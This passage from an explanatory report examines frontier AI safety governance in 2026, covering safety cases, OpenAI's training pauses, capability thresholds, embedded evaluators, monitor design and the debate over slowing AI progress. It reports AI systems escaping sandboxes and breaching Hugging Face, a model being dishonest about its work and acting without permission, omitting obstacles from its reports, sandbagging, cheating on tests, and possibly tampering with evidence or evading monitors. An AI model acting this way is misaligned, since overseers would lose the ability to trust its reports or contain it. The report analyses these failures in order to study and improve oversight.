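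Training also changes the model, so evidence from the first week may no longer hold in the fourth. The developer has to repeat the tests during the run and stop if it finds evidence that defeats a claim. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines a case in which OpenAI discovered that graders had accidentally seen the model's reasoning in some of its RL training. That would defeat any claim that the reasoning had been kept out of grading. OpenAI presented evidence that the mistake had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed. A defeated claim doesn't have to end a project, but the developer needs new evidence before it relies on the conclusion again.

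Safety is hardest to demonstrate for a model that might tamper with the evidence. In its sketches of hypothetical safety cases, Anthropic considers a developer who can't rule out that its model deliberately underperforms in capability tests or undermines monitoring. Before relying on a clean test result, the developer would have to show that the model could not have produced it by doing either.

### What OpenAI proposed in September

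On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Its guidelines cover the same three areas as the example, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express.

For alignment, agents and people would check training tasks for flaws that a model could exploit, and graders who can't see the model's reasoning would penalize attempts to exploit them. Developers would also track how often the model recognizes tests, and set a level above which the run could not continue. For containment, versions of the model taken from the run would attack the sandbox and every service the model could reach. These attacks carry some risk, so OpenAI wants a safety analysis first. Under the guidelines, monitoring would have high recall, alert a person on call and trigger automatic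 pauses. Developers would also store transcripts where nobody can alter them, so that an agent can't remove evidence investigators would need.

These are good practices, but in a safety case the developer also has to argue that together they keep the risk below a stated limit. The example would fail even if the developer followed all of them, because its containment would not be strong enough for ten million tasks. OpenAI presents the guidelines as an early version of what such a case should include. They cover only RL training, so the developer would need separate arguments for employee use and public release.

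### When a capability triggers new requirements

Developers use capability thresholds to decide which models need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold in one of these areas if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold could create unprecedented ways of causing such harm, and the framework also requires safeguards during its development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

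In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra and was pausing any internal work with the model that lacked stricter security. Acting before knowing whether a model meets the threshold is sensible, because tests can underestimate a model and waiting for proof would leave it less protected.

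By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to give Astra the Critical rating, the first for any of its models. Astra had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones. While taking that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also turned unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system into working attacks.

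The same announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. In tests for misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account checks would have to stop the remaining 8.5%. To test for misaligned actions, OpenAI used a honeypot based on the Hugging Face incident. Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, though evaluation awareness could account for some of the improvement. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

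Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also ties safeguards to thresholds, such as CB-1 for chemical and biological weapons. Such policies have usually specified when to stop as well. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes conditions for halting development and deployment if a developer's safeguards can't manage the risk. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 24 February 2026, weakened its commitment to stop. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

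The argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead. But companies are under the most pressure to cut corners, and most need to pause, when they are closely matched. None of them has a significant lead then, so a pause that depends on having one is least likely.

### The decisions of 2026

OpenAI stopped or held back work three times between August and October.

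| Decision | Trigger | What stopped | What OpenAI required or planned next | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August pause | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible Critical rating | RL on models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned RL run; Astra work without the new controls | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and more evidence of alignment | The large run restarted on 28 August, and OpenAI released Astra in September |
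| September pause | An agent in training reached the internet | Training and internal use of the most capable models, for 11 days | Attacks on its own defenses, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests | The public release | More RL on the same base model | OpenAI released the GPT-6.2 models on 17 November |

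The August pause may have been the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI reviewed each kind of work separately and moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered. Under OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff also had to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a critical alert was false. This rule improved on the response in June, when staff let a run continue after an alert, because uncertainty was now a reason to stop.

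OpenAI had designed the new containment so that no single compromised job or supporting service could open a way to the internet. Twenty-three days after the large run restarted, a configuration error still gave an agent limited internet access. Monitoring caught the escape, but OpenAI had been too confident in one of the claims behind its decision to resume.

Before resuming training in October, OpenAI had agents attack its research environments. The agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws and configuration mistakes, which OpenAI then fixed. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but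 had not released a new version.

This was a better test than a design review because it found weaknesses OpenAI had not known about, but it provides only modest assurance. In a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI said the tests had found no easy way for the agents to get online without being detected by its monitoring. There could still be routes that are hard to exploit, or easier ones that monitoring would detect. If OpenAI relies on monitoring to cover the easier routes, its responders have to be fast enough to stop an agent that uses one.

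OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behavior. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, telling The Wall Street Journal that the model was not always honest about what it had done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. No capability threshold covers these faults. When OpenAI updated its framework in 2025, it listed undermining safeguards as a subject for research but set no High or Critical level for it. In August the company acknowledged that it needed an approach beyond the framework.

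The GPT-6.2 models make it harder to tell how serious an alignment problem must be for OpenAI to stop a release. They came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that they performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. This is also a failure to be honest about their work, though it may be less serious than the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more evaluation awareness. If OpenAI published a limit on how much worse a new model may score, outsiders could check whether it treated the two releases consistently.

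GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released publicly after rating it High for AI self-improvement. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, the company describes how such a model could alter evaluation results or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments. The damage might look like ordinary work and affect decisions about later models. A safety case for the next model therefore needs evidence that the current model had no way to alter.

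Anthropic also stopped some of its work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic maintained in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. The likely background is an incident it disclosed in July, in which its models breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. Both companies stopped only part of their work, and Axios notes that neither was stopping development.

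### Who checks the decision

At OpenAI, the first check is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, which recommends safeguards. Senior management can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, a 2025 comparison, describes similar arrangements at Anthropic, which referred high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and at Google DeepMind, which used internal safety councils. These bodies have access to confidential evidence and can act quickly. But most of the people involved work for the company or are responsible for its success, and at OpenAI management can overrule the group's advice.

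Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access to its systems and staff. In September, Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give these evaluators the same access as employees. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. Mowshowitz sets out the terms of the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits of the first assessment |
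|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest RL run | One run; OpenAI and METR have not agreed on the scope of a broader test of monitoring |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of alignment tests used after training | Six weeks; it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
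| Goodfire | The model's internal activity during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assessment comes closest to checking a safety case. It will examine whether training rewarded subversion, whether difficult tests provoke it, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. This improves on the earlier review of OpenAI's monitor, in which testers could not disclose what the company had removed. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently.

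OpenAI says the restrictions balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, can talk only to certain people, and aren't assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also object that the structure makes it easy to hide information. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues why outside auditors still had to negotiate for access that Altman had already promised. The three have a personal stake, since OpenAI ostensibly fired them for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration, but their objection is consistent with the published limits.

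GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear way to escalate serious findings. Continuous access matters because a developer can change its safeguards after a short assessment ends. An escalation procedure would let evaluators report a dangerous run to someone outside management if management refused to stop it.

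In October three US agencies published ten practices for handling incidents in training and evaluation. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that they recommend using outside auditors, writing shutdown policies, and checking that monitors, logs and containment work before restarting an agent. They also recommend starting or resuming a run only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. The practices are voluntary, so the company still decides whether to proceed, although investigators could later compare its conduct with the recommendations.

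Binding law covers only part of this process. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act impose duties on frontier developers. Under these laws, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies its risk process to publicly released models and, in some cases, to internal use of models that might circumvent oversight. But many of the decisions in August and September concerned unreleased models that were still in training. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect how California carries out its law to influence AI governance elsewhere.

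California has also sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, and that OpenAI puts growth ahead of safety. A court could test those claims against internal records the public has never seen. But a lawsuit usually comes after the damage, so it would affect the next training run mainly by making carelessness more expensive.

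### Rules and safety culture

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He then resigned, arguing that AI companies need to look beyond specific rules and laws to their culture. Robinson, as quoted by Mowshowitz, writes that frontier developers should operate like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy and planning that one human error doesn't cause a disaster. As far as he knows, he never met a colleague in his three and a half years at OpenAI who had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also wants new science before anyone builds much more capable systems, because he thinks researchers don't yet know how to align them.

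Mowshowitz also concludes that people determined to game a set of rules will always find a way. The history of these safeguards shows how a company can do this without breaking a written rule. It can relax a threshold as its models approach it, report monitoring coverage for only the best-covered traffic, or keep testing until a model passes. Good rules can also fail without bad intent if tired staff dismiss an alert because most earlier ones were false.

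Joshua Achiam of OpenAI accepted the core of Robinson's criticism, agreeing that AI companies have not adopted enough professional safety engineering from other fields. He said that practices suited to the models of 2025 can no longer prevent serious incidents. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, defended the company's habit of releasing models in steps and learning from their use. He argued that if further scaling is too dangerous, developers will have learned this through that process. Miles Brundage, who regrets helping to popularize the approach, replied that it had also given companies license to be sloppy, because they released products with known flaws. OpenAI's official answer consists mostly of new procedures. The company points to its safety cases, its pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, and accepts that the requirements slow its releases.

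The shelved release is the best evidence for OpenAI's side, since the company gave up a product over faults that no capability threshold covered, but it does not answer Robinson's point about expertise. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. It proposes standards for how AI companies organize and govern themselves, partly to ensure that they use the control methods they already have.

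Such standards could let an auditor check parts of a safety culture, such as whether the engineer on duty may stop an expensive run without permission, how often engineers have done so on uncertain evidence, and what happened to their careers afterwards. Surprise drills would show whether staff follow the 30-minute rule when a deadline is close. The auditor could also look for decisions in which management overruled its safety advisers and ask to see the reasons.

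## Whether defenses can keep pace with capabilities

Even a developer with good rules and careful staff needs time to find a weakness, fix it and test the fix. If a new model arrives before that work is finished, the developer has to rely on safeguards built for the previous one.

To tell whether defenses are keeping pace, someone has to measure the same things repeatedly. Three measures would cover most of what matters.

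| Measure | What it would track | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented per attempt | The share of harmful attempts that safeguards stop, on comparable tests | Comparisons between particular models, and SecureBio's repeated biology tests |
| Time to a working defense | The months between a new dangerous capability and protection for the people it threatens | Individual cases |
| Share of activity monitored | The share of all model use that a working monitor examines | Estimates for different kinds of traffic at different times |

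None of these defenses has a public record comparable to METR's record of capabilities, which goes back to 2019. The published figures for OpenAI's monitoring coverage describe different sets of traffic, so they don't show whether coverage rose or fell.

Total harm can grow even as safeguards stop a larger share of attacks. If safeguards cut the success rate of attacks from 2% to 0.5%, but the number of attacks rises from 1,000 to 10,000, successful attacks rise from 20 to 50. A useful record would therefore include the number of attempts.

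### How fast capabilities are growing

METR defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In January, METR (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, gives a doubling time of four months. Over two years, the horizon would grow about 13-fold at the slower rate and 64-fold at the faster one.

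The horizon has also become harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how cheating was scored, because counting a cheating attempt as a success gives a longer horizon than counting it as a failure. Sol exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that measurements may come well after a model's release, or never, because METR has limited capacity.

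*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents METR's latest tests of public models. Newsroom America reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Developers need a new evaluation whenever they discover a new kind of failure, so models are still poor at part of the work that defense requires.

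Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's test of hacking by exploiting known flaws, so that test can't measure further progress.

### Whether progress itself is speeding up

Between August and October, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimates overall that progress has roughly doubled in speed, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

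The index may exaggerate the speedup because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster. But METR thinks it could be underestimating the effect of AI taking over more of the research. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

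Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied in a post, which ETV Bharat reproduced in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing what drives the speedup could show others how to go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

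Developers' other figures are weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these estimates little weight because respondents put little effort into them and because one person's productivity gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing. OpenAI has reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). That figure measures how much agents worked and is limited evidence of what they achieved.

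Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks badly overstate what models can do in real research. Using data that OpenAI and Google have published about their staff's use of agents, Naam estimates that agents can handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. The gap for OpenAI remains even though Naam raised its figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

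A gap of 33 times is only about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. Naam's evidence about growth therefore matters more than the gap. He finds that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark extrapolations predict. This may be because staff hand over harder tasks as models improve, which could keep success rates flat. But if the slow growth is real, benchmarks are a poor guide to how soon AI will automate research.

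Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Their analysis does not show how much of the gain came from AI. Their result is compatible with METR's finding about training compute if Anthropic spent the extra money on other things, such as staff or experiments.

Whether progress appears to be accelerating also depends on which models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that public models alone can support a story of one jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that story out. If he is right, outsiders who track only released models would notice an acceleration late.

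Even if Naam is right, attackers may benefit from models that fail most of the time. An attack that works in 1% of independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries, provided nobody catches the attacker first. Defenders can also use an unreliable model to search for flaws, because they can test each result. But low reliability is a bigger problem for monitors and patches, which have to work nearly every time.

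### How quickly defenses respond

A new model can do better on one defensive measure and worse on another. GPT-6 Astra resisted prompt injection better than its predecessor, but a reasoning monitor caught far less of its sandbagging, or hidden underperformance. Averaging the two results would be misleading, because better protection against prompt injection does nothing to reveal sandbagging.

A defense can also weaken sooner than developers expect. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra's ability to work without written reasoning arrived well ahead of forecast.

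Response times are known only from individual cases. PHP's maintainers, for example, needed two months to release their fix. OpenAI had its larger monitoring system running by late October, about three and a half months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. These cases are too different to show whether defenders are getting faster.

Recognizing a dangerous capability also takes time. Anthropic's early-warning threshold is the point where AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold.

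On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. But the review appeared 16 weeks after 15 July, and a time horizon that doubles every four months would have nearly doubled by then. An early-warning threshold is meant to leave some room for delay, but this helps only if the developer has nearly finished the safeguards when a model reaches it.

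Evaluators learn less from a faster assessment. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days before the model's release in September, to assess whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research. It did not try to verify whether the model met any threshold in the company's policies.

Rodriguez points out that faster progress leaves less time to check each model before it helps build the next. Suppose a new generation arrives every six months, and the developer needs four months to test the model's safeguards, repair them and confirm the repairs work. That leaves two months to spare. If progress doubles in speed and a generation arrives every three months, the developer falls a month further behind with each generation, unless the safety work also gets faster.

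### How long a head start defenders need

Software defense is the easiest case to calculate, because defenders often get a model before attackers do and can use the time to repair their systems. Suppose attackers obtain a capability L months after defenders. Defenders take d months to find a flaw and f months to fix it. Once the fix is available, the share of machines without it halves every h months. When attackers arrive, the share still exposed is:

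exposed share = 2^(−(L − d − f)/h)

If L is no greater than d + f, no fix is available when attackers arrive, so every machine is exposed. With L = 6, d = 1, f = 2 and h = 3, defenders have three months to install the fix, and half the machines are still exposed when attackers arrive.

Average patching times give a rough value for h. If the unpatched share halves at regular intervals, h is the average patching time multiplied by ln 2, or about 0.69. The 491-day estimate for health care gives an h of about 11 months, and 90 days, the slow end of the range for other sectors, gives about two months.

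| Attackers' lag (L) | Exposed with h = 2 months | Exposed with h = 3 months | Exposed with h = 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 months | 35% | 50% | 83% |
| 12 months | 4% | 13% | 57% |
| 18 months | 0.6% | 3% | 39% |

The lags in the table are assumptions. For attackers who use open-weight models, L is the time those models take to match the restricted ones at hacking, which may differ from their lag on general benchmarks. L also varies by flaw, and is zero for flaws that attackers can already find with mid-tier models.

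Defenders would also lose their head start if an attacker stole a model as soon as its training finished. Paul Christiano told Patel that security at frontier developers is not strong enough to keep very powerful models, or the techniques for building them, from leaking.

Faster progress can also shorten a head start. If models on both sides improve twice as fast, a six-month lead shrinks to three months. With h = 3, the exposed share then rises from 50% to 100%, even though the capability gap between attackers and defenders has not narrowed. If only the leading developer speeds up, its lead grows, provided it can keep its models and methods secret.

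The calculation favors defenders by assuming that attackers must find the flaw unaided. If attackers instead work it out from the published patch within a week, about 95% of machines are still exposed when h = 3 months, however long the original lag was. If automatic updates cut h to two days, only about 9% would still be exposed after a week.

Stronger models mainly reduce the time to find and fix a flaw. In the first example, finding the flaw instantly lowers the exposed share from 50% to 40%, while halving h lowers it to 25%. Finding flaws faster can also slow fixes by adding to maintainers' backlogs. If a backlog like Patch the Planet's raises f to 12 months, attackers with a six-month lag arrive before the fix exists.

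### The argument for scaling in order to defend

The need for defense is the strongest reason Pachocki sees for continuing to train smarter models quickly. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Attackers or less careful developers will obtain stronger models even if a careful developer stops.
2. Existing models are too weak to defend against them.
3. The careful developer can get its new models to defenders in time.
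4. The new models will do what the defenders want.
5. Training and using them will prevent more harm than it causes.

Stronger models will probably spread, but this depends partly on what careful developers do. Others can copy a leading model by distillation, steal its weights or learn from its success which methods work. If the leaders slowed down, some followers would too. A government with its own program might not, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

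Existing models may be good enough for much of the defensive work. They already find software flaws faster than people can fix them. Pachocki describes the present as a "narrow window" for securing critical systems with the best available models, which doesn't require training a new one. Stronger models become necessary if attackers use methods that existing models can't recognize or counter. Attackers could do so before defenders see a clear example, so waiting for proof would also be risky.

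Getting models to defenders in time has been hard, as OpenCode found when safety filters cut off its help. Access alone also doesn't remove delays in patching. A better model can speed up medical device testing or write clearer instructions for a small hospital's staff, but it can't restart a machine that is keeping a patient alive, or manufacture or deliver a vaccine.

The least secure premise is that new models will do what defenders want. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, which defenders also need. A defensive agent would also need broad access to the systems it protects, so it would do more damage if it misbehaved. Pachocki acknowledges that alignment may not outpace general intelligence by enough. He also doesn't think any developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

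He therefore draws a narrower conclusion than the argument might suggest. He warns that the need for defense must not become "an excuse for recklessness", and wants developers to scale only as far as their confidence in safety allows. Somebody can always imagine a stronger attacker, so the argument could justify almost any training run. A developer that relies on it should name the threat, explain why its current models can't counter it, and say which defenders will receive the new model and when.

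The idea that protective technology should come first is much older than frontier AI models. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, arguing that society should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which favors technologies that protect people without concentrating power.

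The main objection is that many technologies can be used for both attack and defense. General-purpose models are a particularly clear example, because training them to understand software improves both. Protective tools can also cause harm, since an agent that finds software flaws can help a thief and a monitoring tool can help an employer spy on staff. Someone also has to decide which technologies count as protective, and developers have a commercial interest in that decision.

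These objections apply less to narrower investments such as DNA screening, automatic updates, vaccine factories and secure training clusters, which are of little use to an attacker. Several also shorten delays that stronger models don't affect, such as the time operators take to install a patch. A developer that wants to favor defense could fund these first, then train a stronger model if a specific danger remains.

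### Whether a weaker model can monitor a stronger one

Within a company, monitors must keep up with the agents they watch. The newest model is usually the most capable monitor, but it may be misaligned in the same way as the agent. A developer can instead use what researchers call a trusted monitor, an older model that the developer has good reason to believe won't deliberately help an agent evade detection, perhaps because the model is too weak to do so effectively.

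A monitor that is less capable than the agent it watches still has some advantages. Checking an action is often easier than planning it, just as a bank clerk can notice an unauthorized transfer without being able to hack the bank. The monitor can also read the agent's reasoning, activations and network records, possibly without the agent detecting this. But a weak monitor may fail to recognize misconduct that takes the form of a subtle flaw in thousands of lines of code. In OpenAI's comparison of monitors, its larger model also performed better.

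METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) lists establishing scaling laws for automated monitors among the organization's goals. Such laws could predict a monitor's performance from its capability and that of the agent it monitors. Developers could then estimate when an existing monitor would become too weak, before a new agent exposed the problem.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a monitor as capable as the agent it watches catches 80% of misconduct, or four cases for every one it misses. Suppose also that this ratio halves each time the agent's time horizon doubles relative to the monitor's. If horizons double every four months and the trusted monitor is a year older than the agent, the agent is three doublings ahead. The monitor then catches only one case for every two it misses, or 33%.

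If progress speeds up so that horizons double every two months, the same one-year age gap becomes six doublings, and recall falls to about 6%. To keep recall at 33%, the developer would have to use a monitor no more than six months old, so it would have half as long to establish that a new model is trustworthy. Real monitors may lose accuracy more slowly, but under any rule of this kind, the time needed to establish trust limits how fast the developer can safely move.

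Alternatively, the developer can have the strongest model monitor copies of itself and test it with planted misconduct. A monitor that ignores the planted cases is unreliable, but one that reports them all may have recognized them as tests and may still let real misconduct pass. The strong monitor can also unintentionally miss the same things as the agent. Using both a weak and a strong monitor is safer than choosing one, provided the developer tests them together, because the weak model is less likely to protect the agent and the strong one is more likely to understand what the agent did.

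People can examine the cases where the two disagree, but they need access to the underlying records because a model's summary can be misleading. METR found this when it investigated the Hugging Face incident.

### The dispute over slowing down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI research. They argued that the world may need the option to buy time, and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not call for an immediate slowdown. The signatories include Pachocki, Kaplan and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

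Some signatories went further in added comments. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried that new models will soon make misuse and misalignment significantly more damaging every couple of weeks, and that efforts to reduce the risks will not keep up. Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

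In a September essay, Amodei called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures have time to catch up, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, which seems at odds with the call. But much of that progress came before the essay, so the finding doesn't show whether the call had any effect.

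Christiano would probably slow down AI development now. He thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and that building AI in the fastest and easiest way would make a takeover about as likely as not. He told Patel that there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence arriving within a year if developers don't slow down. Christiano says these estimates are his own judgment and that no quantitative model or comparable history supports them.

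His case for acting early depends less on them. He wants developers to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, a developer that discovers a serious problem during an intelligence explosion might be unable to slow down, because a rival could steal the model and continue. Someone who thinks a takeover is far less likely could still accept this argument if they think developers may one day need to stop.

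Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed with Amodei's call, The Indian Express reports. Several serious arguments support their side. A slowdown delays better defensive models along with dangerous ones and postpones medical and scientific benefits. If some developers refuse to join, or join and cheat, the most capable models may end up with the least careful companies or governments. Rules to prevent this would give somebody considerable power over research.

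In the timing model, a pause postpones the arrival of new capabilities, which gives maintainers time to clear their backlog and operators time to install fixes. It doesn't stop attackers from catching up with models that already exist, so L stays the same for those models' capabilities. The benefit is lost if companies outside the agreement reach the new capabilities on the original schedule, or if nobody uses the extra months for repairs.

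Another objection is that progress may not be accelerating, which would give developers more time than those calling for a slowdown believe. Naam wants policy to start from data about real work, and calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers who gave agents open-ended research questions, told MIT Technology Review he wasn't surprised that models fall short on such tasks. He welcomed METR's more creative tests but said much more work is needed.

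Companies and governments can agree on a rule without settling this disagreement. They could make permission for a larger training run depend on measured defenses, such as a monitor's recall on the newest model or the time needed to repair a serious flaw. The rule would rarely delay developers if progress is as slow in practice as Naam believes, because defenses would have time to meet the standard, but it would delay them often if METR's estimate is right. Either way, developers would first have to publish these measurements regularly, in a form outsiders could check.
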